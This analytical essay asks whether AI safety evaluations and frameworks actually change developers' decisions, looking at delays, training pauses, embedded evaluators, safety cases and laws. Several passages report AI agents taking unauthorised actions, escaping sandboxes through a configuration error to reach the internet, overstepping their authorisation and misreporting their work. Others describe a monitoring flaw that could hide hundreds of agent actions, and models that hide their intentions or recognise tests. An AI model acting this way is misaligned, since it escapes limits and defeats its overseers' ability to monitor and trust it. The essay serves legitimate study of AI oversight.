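The shortage of accidents is the biggest obstacle to repeating the earlier studies for AI. Suppose each developer has a serious accident once every two years on average, and a new procedure halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, researchers would need about 94 company-years of records with the procedure and as many without it. With five companies in each group, that would take almost 19 years. In surgery, by contrast, fewer than 8,000 patients were enough to detect a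 halving of the death rate.

AI models also change much faster than surgical operations or chemical plants. A hospital can use the same checklist for years because human bodies stay the same, while a developer may release a much more capable model before a long study of the last one is finished. Aviation falls in between, since the 737 MAX was a new version of a 1960s aircraft and Boeing's mistakes concerned the changes. Unlike aircraft parts, some AI models also behave better because someone is testing them.

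Standards for testing AI are also less mature. Before the surgical checklist included antibiotics, studies had found that giving them at the right time reduced wound infections by 33% to 88%. No one has measured a similar link between any test of an AI model's biological knowledge and real attacks. A developer could therefore follow its procedure more faithfully than Ontario's hospitals seem to have followed theirs and still not make anyone safer. Kroll and colleagues themselves note that there is little research on whether documenting AI systems improves safety.

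They also narrow their argument by concentrating on harm from systems already in use and setting aside extreme risks from hypothetical future AI. Much of what safety frameworks cover lies between the two. For example, a model might help someone with a pandemic pathogen before anyone has seen that happen. A company can learn from past disasters to act on hazards its staff already know about, but those disasters are less useful for finding new hazards.

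These objections cast more doubt on the numbers than on the findings about organisations. NASA's safety staff needed their own money and analysts because nobody knew how badly foam could damage a wing. If accidents are too rare to reveal a weak procedure, it matters more whether the people running it are free to report what they find.

Smaller incidents may be common enough to count, since California alone alleges 80 at OpenAI. But King and Lenox could compare chemical firms only because the government had defined what to report and required both members and non-members to report it. A similar study of AI developers would need a shared definition of an incident and a requirement that every developer report incidents, including those without a safety framework.

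## Decisions that safety evaluations changed

A statistical study of many developers is years away, but individual decisions can show whether a safety test ever changes what a company does. Since early 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have delayed, restricted or cancelled several models and paused some training, both citing safety. Sometimes a model had come close to a threshold in the company's framework. In other cases the company was responding to an accident, or its executives acted on their own judgement.

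### Thresholds that led to stronger safeguards

In February 2025 Anthropic was about to launch Claude 3.7 Sonnet when members of its safety team told the chief executive, Dario Amodei, that they were worried people could use the model to make biological weapons. Rivals were preparing launches, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. He told the team to take the time it needed for thorough tests, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays a Bloomberg report. After almost a week the testers concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic launched it slightly late.

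The delay was short, but a bad result could have had much larger consequences. The testers finished before the decision, and Anthropic's written policy already set out what would follow from their results. A model above the ASL-3 threshold needed filters for dangerous answers and better protection against theft. If these weren't ready, the company had to weaken the model or postpone the launch.

Three months later, Anthropic applied the ASL-3 protections for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. No public incident had forced it to act, but it could no longer show that the risk of misuse was low. The model still went on sale, though the filters took engineering time and annoyed some customers.

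OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra in cybersecurity led to a restricted release. The company began releasing the model on 3 September, two days after it confirmed the rating. It limited the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers and made the public version refuse advanced hacking requests. OpenAI presumably lost some business from security firms, but it still launched the model. The rating came after the Hugging Face break-in, which may have made OpenAI more cautious about a borderline result.

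By November OpenAI was selling ordinary subscribers two more models rated Critical. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol both reached Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. Astra was also OpenAI's first public model to reach High in AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI responded with wider monitoring and stricter filters. The framework allows this, but the rating will have protected very few people if users can get around the filters.

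### Pauses after incidents

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it was preparing to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. The Hugging Face break-in a month earlier may have contributed to these decisions. The rule on halting development at Critical may have contributed too, because OpenAI already suspected that Astra had reached that level. Altman cited a wider pattern of misaligned behaviour, so it is hard to tell which mattered most.

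Anthropic at first saw no need to pause, but it took similar steps by the end of August, after its Claude models had acted without authorisation. It moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Researchers from pretraining, the initial stage of training, took on security work, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet security criteria before its members could return to their old jobs. Such criteria are stricter than a fixed end date, but Anthropic both wrote them and judged whether each team had met them.

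OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models and restarted both 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause must therefore have begun around 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, but other accounts give 20 September. If NDTV's date is right, OpenAI waited about 18 days before it stopped.

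During the pause, which an accident had caused, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own set-up, and used them to escape their isolated environments, move between systems and reach the live internet. These results determined what OpenAI had to repair before it could end the pause. It restarted only after fixing the weaknesses and cutting off internet access for training.

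The outside check was weaker. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. An agent could have used one of these weaknesses to hide hundreds of its actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

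### Models that companies held back

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the release at the end of September. Moon's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that the model had not met OpenAI's safety standards. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) gives OpenAI's own, milder explanation, which was that the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done.

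This case is the best evidence that evaluation can override a launch date, because internal tests stopped a planned product. OpenAI mentioned no threshold when it explained the decision, so the decision appears to have been discretionary. OpenAI also made it about a week after the September pause began, when executives had good reason to worry about models that exceed their authority.

OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra and instead launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer for an upgrade, depending on the planned release date in October. For part of that time, Anthropic clearly had the best model on the market, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

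The decision may have hurt OpenAI less than it seems. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2% higher than GPT-6 Astra on one test of agents, at less than a third of the cost, according to InfoCity. If OpenAI already expected to have such a model by November, it could skip a version without losing much. Customers also dislike a model that oversteps its instructions and misreports its work, so product managers may have agreed with the safety testers. Results for both models on the same tests would show whether OpenAI had fixed these problems or only moved on to the next version.

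In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos model to a small group of companies, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco. It warned that the model might be used in cyberattacks if software makers couldn't first test it against their own defences, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026). Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post very critical of Anthropic, quotes this remark.

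This was the longest delay, and it began before the summer's break-ins. But very large models are expensive to run, and Anthropic may not have had enough suitable chips to offer Mythos to everyone. Its competitors also seemed somewhat behind, which made waiting less risky.

### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published on 30 November, Amodei wrote that these models would need "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, LessWrong). Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

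Press accounts differ on what Anthropic paused. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) refers to a release in its headline but mostly describes later training. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic "paused training", before the November start date. A CNN report carried by Scripps News says Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models. Tech Trenches describes a narrower hold on some newer models until the filters against misuse improve.

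These accounts are consistent if Anthropic postponed a training run that had not begun and also withheld some finished models from the general public. It did not interrupt a run or withdraw a product. Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay does not affect the Claude models already on sale. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

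Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees, including senior technical leaders, from the teams that build its models to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It had already moved dozens. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so 100 is about 2% of its staff but must be a larger share of the teams that lose them. Nolan reports that the earlier group moved indefinitely, while the engineers who changed jobs in August could return once their teams met the security criteria.

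Anthropic has already begun some of this work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues and set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. The number of fixes shows how much work Anthropic has done, but to find out whether the model weights are now harder to steal, it would need to have skilled attackers try.

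Under the third measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research on more capable successors, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Staff can use the model for alignment, security and safety work as soon as Anthropic has cleared it for internal use. Amodei called the wait an experiment, and he wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days for significantly more capable models.

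A two-week wait delays research very little. If a new model lets researchers work 10% faster than the previous one, they lose about 1.4 days of work at the old speed by waiting 14 days for it, and 9 days by waiting 90. The main benefit of the shorter wait may be that testers get two weeks to examine a finished model before it helps to build the next one. But Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work, and Tech Trenches points out that Amodei didn't say anyone would check or publish which projects used the model.

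Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and he did not attribute it to a failed test. The announcement is therefore better evidence that Anthropic will give up time and staff for safety than that a particular evaluation caused the delay.

### Thresholds, incidents and discretion

The table compares the nine decisions. "None known" means that neither the company nor the press reports described here mention one.

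| Decision | What prompted it | Main cost | Written rule | Earlier incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet delayed, February 2025 | Safety staff's concern about biological weapons | About a week | Yes, for any model above the ASL-3 threshold | None known |
| Claude Opus 4 released with ASL-3 protections, May 2025 | Tests that could not show a low risk of misuse | Filters, which also blocked harmless requests | Yes, once Anthropic treated the threshold as crossed | None known |
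| Mythos held back, February to June 2026 | Hacking ability | Much of a lead of several months | None known | None known |
| OpenAI's training pause, August 2026 | Misaligned behaviour, including the Hugging Face break-in | Two weeks of some training | Possibly the rule for Critical models | Yes |
| Anthropic's partial pause, August 2026 | Unauthorised actions by Claude | New features, and the time of about 150 engineers | None known | Yes |
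| GPT-6 Astra restricted, September 2026 | Expert assessments and hacking tests | Limits on its hacking abilities | Yes, at Critical | Yes |
| OpenAI's training pause, September 2026 | A model that reached the internet | 11 days | None known | Yes |
| GPT-6.1 Astra cancelled, September 2026 | Internal tests of whether it stayed within its authority | One release | None known | Yes |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay, announced November 2026 | A higher internal standard for security and alignment | At least six weeks, and the work of more than 100 staff | None known | Yes, but Anthropic denies a link |

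Thresholds clearly shaped the decisions on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-6 Astra, and one may have contributed to OpenAI's August pause. That pause and the two other pauses followed incidents. Executives seem to have used their discretion in the remaining three decisions, on Mythos, GPT-6.1 Astra and the pretraining delay.

In the threshold cases, the company always released the model, twice with stronger safeguards. The cancelled release and the longest delays were left to executives' discretion. So safety frameworks seem to be better at getting a company to build protections than at making it delay a release. Those protections are a benefit, but executives who delay one model at their discretion don't have to delay the next.

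Six of the nine decisions came in the five months after the Hugging Face break-in, and three in the year and a half before it. The break-in probably made executives more cautious, though the models had also become more capable and the companies had more reason to publicise their caution. The table leaves out anything the companies did not disclose, such as a launch that went ahead after a bad result, so it shows that evaluations can change decisions but not how often they do.

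### Publicity and stock-market listings

A desire to look responsible doesn't explain the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra very well, because by cancelling it, OpenAI showed customers that it had built a model that overstepped its authority. A company might still delay a model to look responsible. In September, Fortune (2026) observed that OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be competing to show which was more attuned to safety, without slowing down so much that customers left.

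Publicity may explain when Anthropic announced its delay better than why it delayed. The company had already disclosed the delay on 26 October, listing it as a risk to investors in its filing for a stock-market listing. Five weeks later, Amodei presented it as an example of responsible conduct. Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic's warnings in 2026 have repeatedly come close to a product launch or a financing event, though the author admits he can't prove that anyone planned this.

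Such coincidences are weak evidence at a company with so many launches. The listing and Amodei's essay were 11 days apart. If Anthropic had 12 launches or financing events a year, on random dates, any given day would have about a 54% chance of falling within 11 days of at least one of them.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day of the essay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The delay may not have caused the rise, because investors had been able to read about the delay since October. MSCI was also adding the shares to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, which forced some funds to buy them. Unconfirmed rumours had also circulated over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption.

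Still, even a small effect on the share price could outweigh the cost of the delay. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the last quarter before the filing. At that share, such models would account for about $1 billion a week of the third quarter's $16.8 billion in revenue. If a six-week delay lost a tenth of this income, it would cost about $600 million. A 15.9% rise at a company worth around $1.3 trillion adds roughly $200 billion, so if the essay caused one-hundredth of the rise, shareholders gained about $2 billion.

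But Anthropic couldn't have counted on that when it made the decision. It warned in its prospectus that safety measures might slow its progress against competitors and affect revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Mowshowitz thinks the filing played down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company that had delayed training to impress investors would probably have emphasized the delay more before selling them shares.

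A stock market listing is an even weaker explanation for OpenAI's decisions that autumn, because the company had postponed its listing until 2027. But it was still raising private money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, so it did have investors to reassure.

### Legal exposure

Both companies have reason to fear lawsuits. Anthropic told investors that people could sue it over harm its models cause, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. If it had released GPT-6.1 Astra and the model had broken into someone's system, the victim's lawyers could have asked why OpenAI ignored its own test results.

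Fear of liability may well have influenced OpenAI. Even if that was its only concern, the company would still have been acting on the evaluation, because the test result would have made the release legally dangerous. The same fear could also discourage a company from testing, because an unrecorded result can't be used in court.

### Natural gaps and the problem of checking

The LessWrong commenter Archimedes asked whether Anthropic's delay might be "safety-washing". The company could have just finished pretraining other models and might have planned to spend the next few weeks on later stages of their training anyway, in which case the delay would barely affect its plans. The transfer of more than 100 people is harder to explain this way, because those later stages need reinforcement learning staff, and Anthropic is transferring some of them too.

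Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, pointed out that OpenAI had lost a similar amount of time to its own safety problems that autumn. OpenAI's two known training pauses add up to about three and a half weeks, not counting the cancelled release. Anthropic lost less ground by waiting because its closest competitor had also slowed down. But METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks of progress equals about twelve weeks of the previous year's.

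Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The author still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

Jacob Young, another LessWrong commenter, replied to Archimedes that someone at Anthropic would blow the whistle if the company used the announcement as cover to race ahead. That seems likely for an obvious lie. If pretraining had started in December, many engineers would know, and AI company staff have shown they will speak out. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier development.

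Whistleblowers are less likely to expose an exaggerated delay. Anthropic's managers could have set a November date they never expected to meet, and later described the January date as a sacrifice. Few employees would know what the managers had expected, and those who did might see only an ordinary schedule slip. Many of them probably own shares too. An outsider could investigate using training plans from before the decision and records of how Anthropic used its chips between November and January.

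## Arrangements meant to make evaluation binding

Outsiders couldn't confirm Anthropic's delay because the company set both dates and kept all the records. Developers, evaluators and legislators have proposed several arrangements that would make a bad test result harder to ignore, or a company's account of it easier to check. No single arrangement makes an evaluation substantive, because each helps with only one or two of detection, timing, consequence and outside checking.

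### A power to stop

The most direct way to make a test binding is to let someone other than the launch's sponsors block the launch. On 29 September 2026, during its second training pause, OpenAI proposed that several senior managers review each frontier reinforcement learning run and that any one of them be able to veto it. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* lists a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist among the reviewers.

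The Safety Advisory Group can only recommend a delay, so it has to convince an executive to stop. The proposal would give the head of safety a veto, so an executive who wanted to continue would need to convince the head of safety first.

These vetoes may be less independent than the job titles suggest. Two of the three reviewers work in research. The third, Saachi Jain, reported to the vice president of research and safety after the July reorganisation, so vetoing a run might mean stopping her own manager's project. Reporting to the chief executive or the board instead would reduce this conflict. Safety staff could still work alongside researchers, as long as someone outside research set their pay and held the veto.

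OpenAI also proposed holding research managers responsible for safety in their performance reviews. This would give managers a personal incentive to attend to safety, which the published frameworks don't provide. But a manager whose rating falls after each incident has a reason to report fewer incidents, so reviews would also have to reward prompt and full reporting.

OpenAI's board has used a similar power. Zico Kolter, who chairs its safety committee, testified in court that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had delayed others. He said there had been no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign for stronger nonprofit oversight of OpenAI, found this encouraging but noted that the public knows little about when or why the delays happened. Management may have respected the committee, or the delays may have been too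 short to be worth contesting.

Some arrangements allow work to be paused without a meeting. Under rules that OpenAI announced in August, staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious security alert is a false alarm, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The September proposal would go further by automatically pausing a run if nobody responded to a high-priority alert in time.

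With enough repetition, staff could come to follow this rule by rote. If they get 200 alerts a day and one is real, a tired employee who dismisses them all will meet every deadline and be right 99.5% of the time. The company could test whether staff still read the alerts by planting realistic fake attacks and counting how many they catch.

### Safety cases

OpenAI's managers would review a safety case, like those Google DeepMind writes when a model reaches a critical capability level. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers did, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

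Developers using a fixed list of tests usually go ahead with a model unless a test finds a problem, whereas a safety case requires them to argue convincingly that the model is safe before they proceed, so a missing test counts against them. This helps them detect problems, because they must say what could go wrong and how they would know. It also helps with the timing of evaluation if training can't continue before the review.

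For example, one claim in a safety case might be that the agents in a training run can't reach the internet. The developers would support it with the network settings and the results of attempts to break out. OpenAI recommends using versions of the model from the same training run for these attempts, so that the attackers improve along with the model. It also recommends blocking the run if the rate at which the model recognises that it is being tested exceeds a set limit. Automated graders should not see the model's written reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, because a model penalised for what it writes may learn to hide its intentions.

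The proposal covers only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model by employees and customers. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power would be hard. By 18 November, OpenAI said that it had introduced them and that its new requirements were slowing releases. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz wasn't sure the proposal would be enough, but thought it would be far better than current practice if OpenAI carried it out in full.

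Safety cases have failed in other industries. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that led to the accident. The people who prepared it widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. AI developers could make the same mistake by starting from the conclusion that the next model is safe and collecting evidence for it. One precaution is to have a second team, with its own access to the model, argue that the model is unsafe.

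### Time, records and objections

A guaranteed testing period would help with timing, but the rule has to specify which version of the model it applies to. Suppose testers get ten working days with a model, and researchers retrain it on the eighth day. If the period doesn't restart, the testers have two days with the version that customers will use. If it restarts after every significant change, they have ten, and the researchers have a reason to finish their changes early. The rule would still have to define "significant". The testers may also spend the time repeating old automated tests, so a guaranteed period doesn't ensure better testing.

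An internal auditor could check whether they did. Auditors need reliable records, and OpenAI's September proposal includes storing transcripts of what agents did in a form that nobody can edit. An auditor who reports to the board could choose ten training runs at random and compare these transcripts with the safety cases. An auditor who checked only that each run had a signed safety case would not learn whether the safety cases matched what the agents did.

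Protected channels for objections help with every part of an evaluation, because employees often know which test the company dropped or which result it ignored. A dispute at OpenAI shows how easily staff can lose confidence in such channels. In October the company fired three safety researchers for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this.

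Outsiders can't tell who is right. But Balesni says former colleagues are afraid to speak and worry that the company will search their phones for messages to outside groups. If so, even justified firings may have silenced people. A company could reduce this fear by writing down in advance what staff may tell an approved evaluator. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

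### METR's review of Anthropic

Outside evaluators used to get a model for a short time and test it much as a customer would. An embedded evaluator works inside the company with nearly the same access as an employee, and can also see training records and talk to staff. This should help detect problems and strengthen the outside check on the company.

Even without such access, a reviewer can find a flaw in a company's argument. In the spring of 2026, METR examined part of Anthropic's February Risk Report, which argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR expected Anthropic to change the public version in response.

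METR's larger review of Anthropic lasted about 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. METR had data on training and computing power, test results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from using AI in the company's own research, and whether anything would soon slow it down.

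METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It was very unsure of this figure, and thought the true multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. It was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that the use of AI explained about 80% of it. METR saw no convincing evidence of a major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, though it changed its mind about this several times during the review.

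Access changed the result. A system card for one of Anthropic's released models had given the acceleration as 1.7 times. METR's figure on the same kind of index was 1.9 because it included unreleased models that Anthropic had trained since the summer. METR also had informal staff polls in which users of the best internal model said they were around 12 times as productive as without AI. It treated these as very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought and one person's gain doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

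Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's full report of about 100 pages, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR said the public therefore had to rely on METR's judgement more than it considered ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, replied that METR had had "complete independence" to form its conclusions, according to ETV Bharat. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

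The second reason is serious, because a report that helped every developer speed up would add to the danger METR was measuring. But the same reason would also justify hiding almost any detailed evidence about AI research. One compromise would be to let a second group of evaluators read the full report and say publicly whether they agreed with it.

The review mostly covered the pace of development. It did not test whether Anthropic's safeguards worked or whether its staff followed company policy. METR did compare a public Risk Report from August with a private version and other internal data, and said the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. This is a judgement on how candidly Anthropic described a risk, and outsiders without that internal access could not have made it.

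The findings also bear on Anthropic's threshold for a doubling of the rate of AI progress. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, based on her colleagues' report and the wording of the policy. The estimates are too uncertain to confirm this. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the gain, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier rate. With METR's full range of 1.3 to 3, that figure could be from about 1.2 to 2.6.

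There is no sign that the review changed a decision. Amodei published his essay about the pretraining delay on 30 November, 25 days after METR's report, but he attributed the delay to a higher standard of safety. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood against its policy.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

McCandlish described METR's review as separate from the embedded evaluators that Anthropic had promised in September. Anthropic announced those evaluators on 15 October, while the review was still under way. Six METR employees got Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the details of how the models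 are built.

These terms are better for the public than the review's terms. The team can assess Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices, and Anthropic can't veto its findings. Anthropic can still require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR may publicly disagree with them. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish.

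Anthropic is setting up three levels of access for evaluators, and METR is the only group at the highest. Those at the lowest level need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is at that level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report.

Evaluators' financial ties to developers are another concern. METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, though developers give it access to their models. Anthropic will pay Accenture, a consulting firm, for embedded evaluation, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. If a harsh report upset Anthropic,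 Accenture could lose its other business with the company as well as the evaluation contract.

### Whether OpenAI has matched the promise

Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI had tried a form of embedding that summer, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine its monitoring system. The researchers were accompanied on site. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary of it. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two groups could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

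On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will assess the quality of the company's alignment tests. Goodfire, which develops tools for studying what happens inside a model, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers.

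| Arrangement | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic, August to October | The pace of development | Internal data and staff interviews | Anthropic could redact non-public information |
| METR embedded at Anthropic, from October | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people, with access like that of internal risk teams | No veto, and METR can dispute redactions in public |
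| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | The monitoring system | Two people, accompanied on site | A broad summary, with redactions they could not disclose |
| Apollo at OpenAI, four months | Hidden sabotage by models | Six people, with selected models, data and staff | Redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | The quality of alignment tests | Selected models, documents and staff | No results about models used only inside OpenAI |

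OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list contacts its assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can in many cases approve the individual members of the assessors' teams.

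OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors still get more access than outside testers usually do, including some source code, training data and unreleased models.

Apollo's rules on interviews limit what it can publish. Suppose an employee says that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it from other evidence. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, but readers might not learn what the employee said.

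Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This may be the most important gap in what they cover. A second project with Transluce, planned for early 2027, would come closer to such a check because it would include information on how test results affect releases.

Access also doesn't guarantee that evaluators will understand what they see. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. An embedded team with too much material and too little time could easily end up relying on the company's summaries.

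A developer that can choose its evaluators and end the arrangement at any time also has some influence over their reports, even if it redacts nothing, because evaluators need to be invited back. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's June post about GPT-5.6 Sol. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR says it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the participating companies, although customers and legislators might have found those comparisons useful.

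### What the laws require

Governments could make such arrangements compulsory, but so far they have mostly required developers to publish their own rules and follow them. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have imposed safety and testing duties on the largest developers. SB 53, which he signed the following year, was the first American law on frontier developers, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it and report serious incidents to the state. It also protects employees who report catastrophic risks and requires an anonymous internal channel for their reports.

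SB 53 does not require an independent audit, so outsiders may never learn that a developer broke its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic earned from its newer models every ten minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also requires developers to publish a framework and follow it. When the governor signed it in December 2025, the agreed penalties were up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

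The EU's rules are stricter on both audits and fines. Developers that sign its code of practice must have independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover for developers of general-purpose models. A company with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined $1.5 billion, which could exceed the profit from a rushed launch.

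| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act and code of practice (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish or submit a framework? | Publish | Publish, from January 2027 | Submit to the AI Office, for signatories of the code |
| Independent evaluation? | Not required | Not required | Generally required by the code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher |

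None of these laws requires official approval before a release. They help most with the outside check, and they add some consequence for developers that ignore their frameworks.

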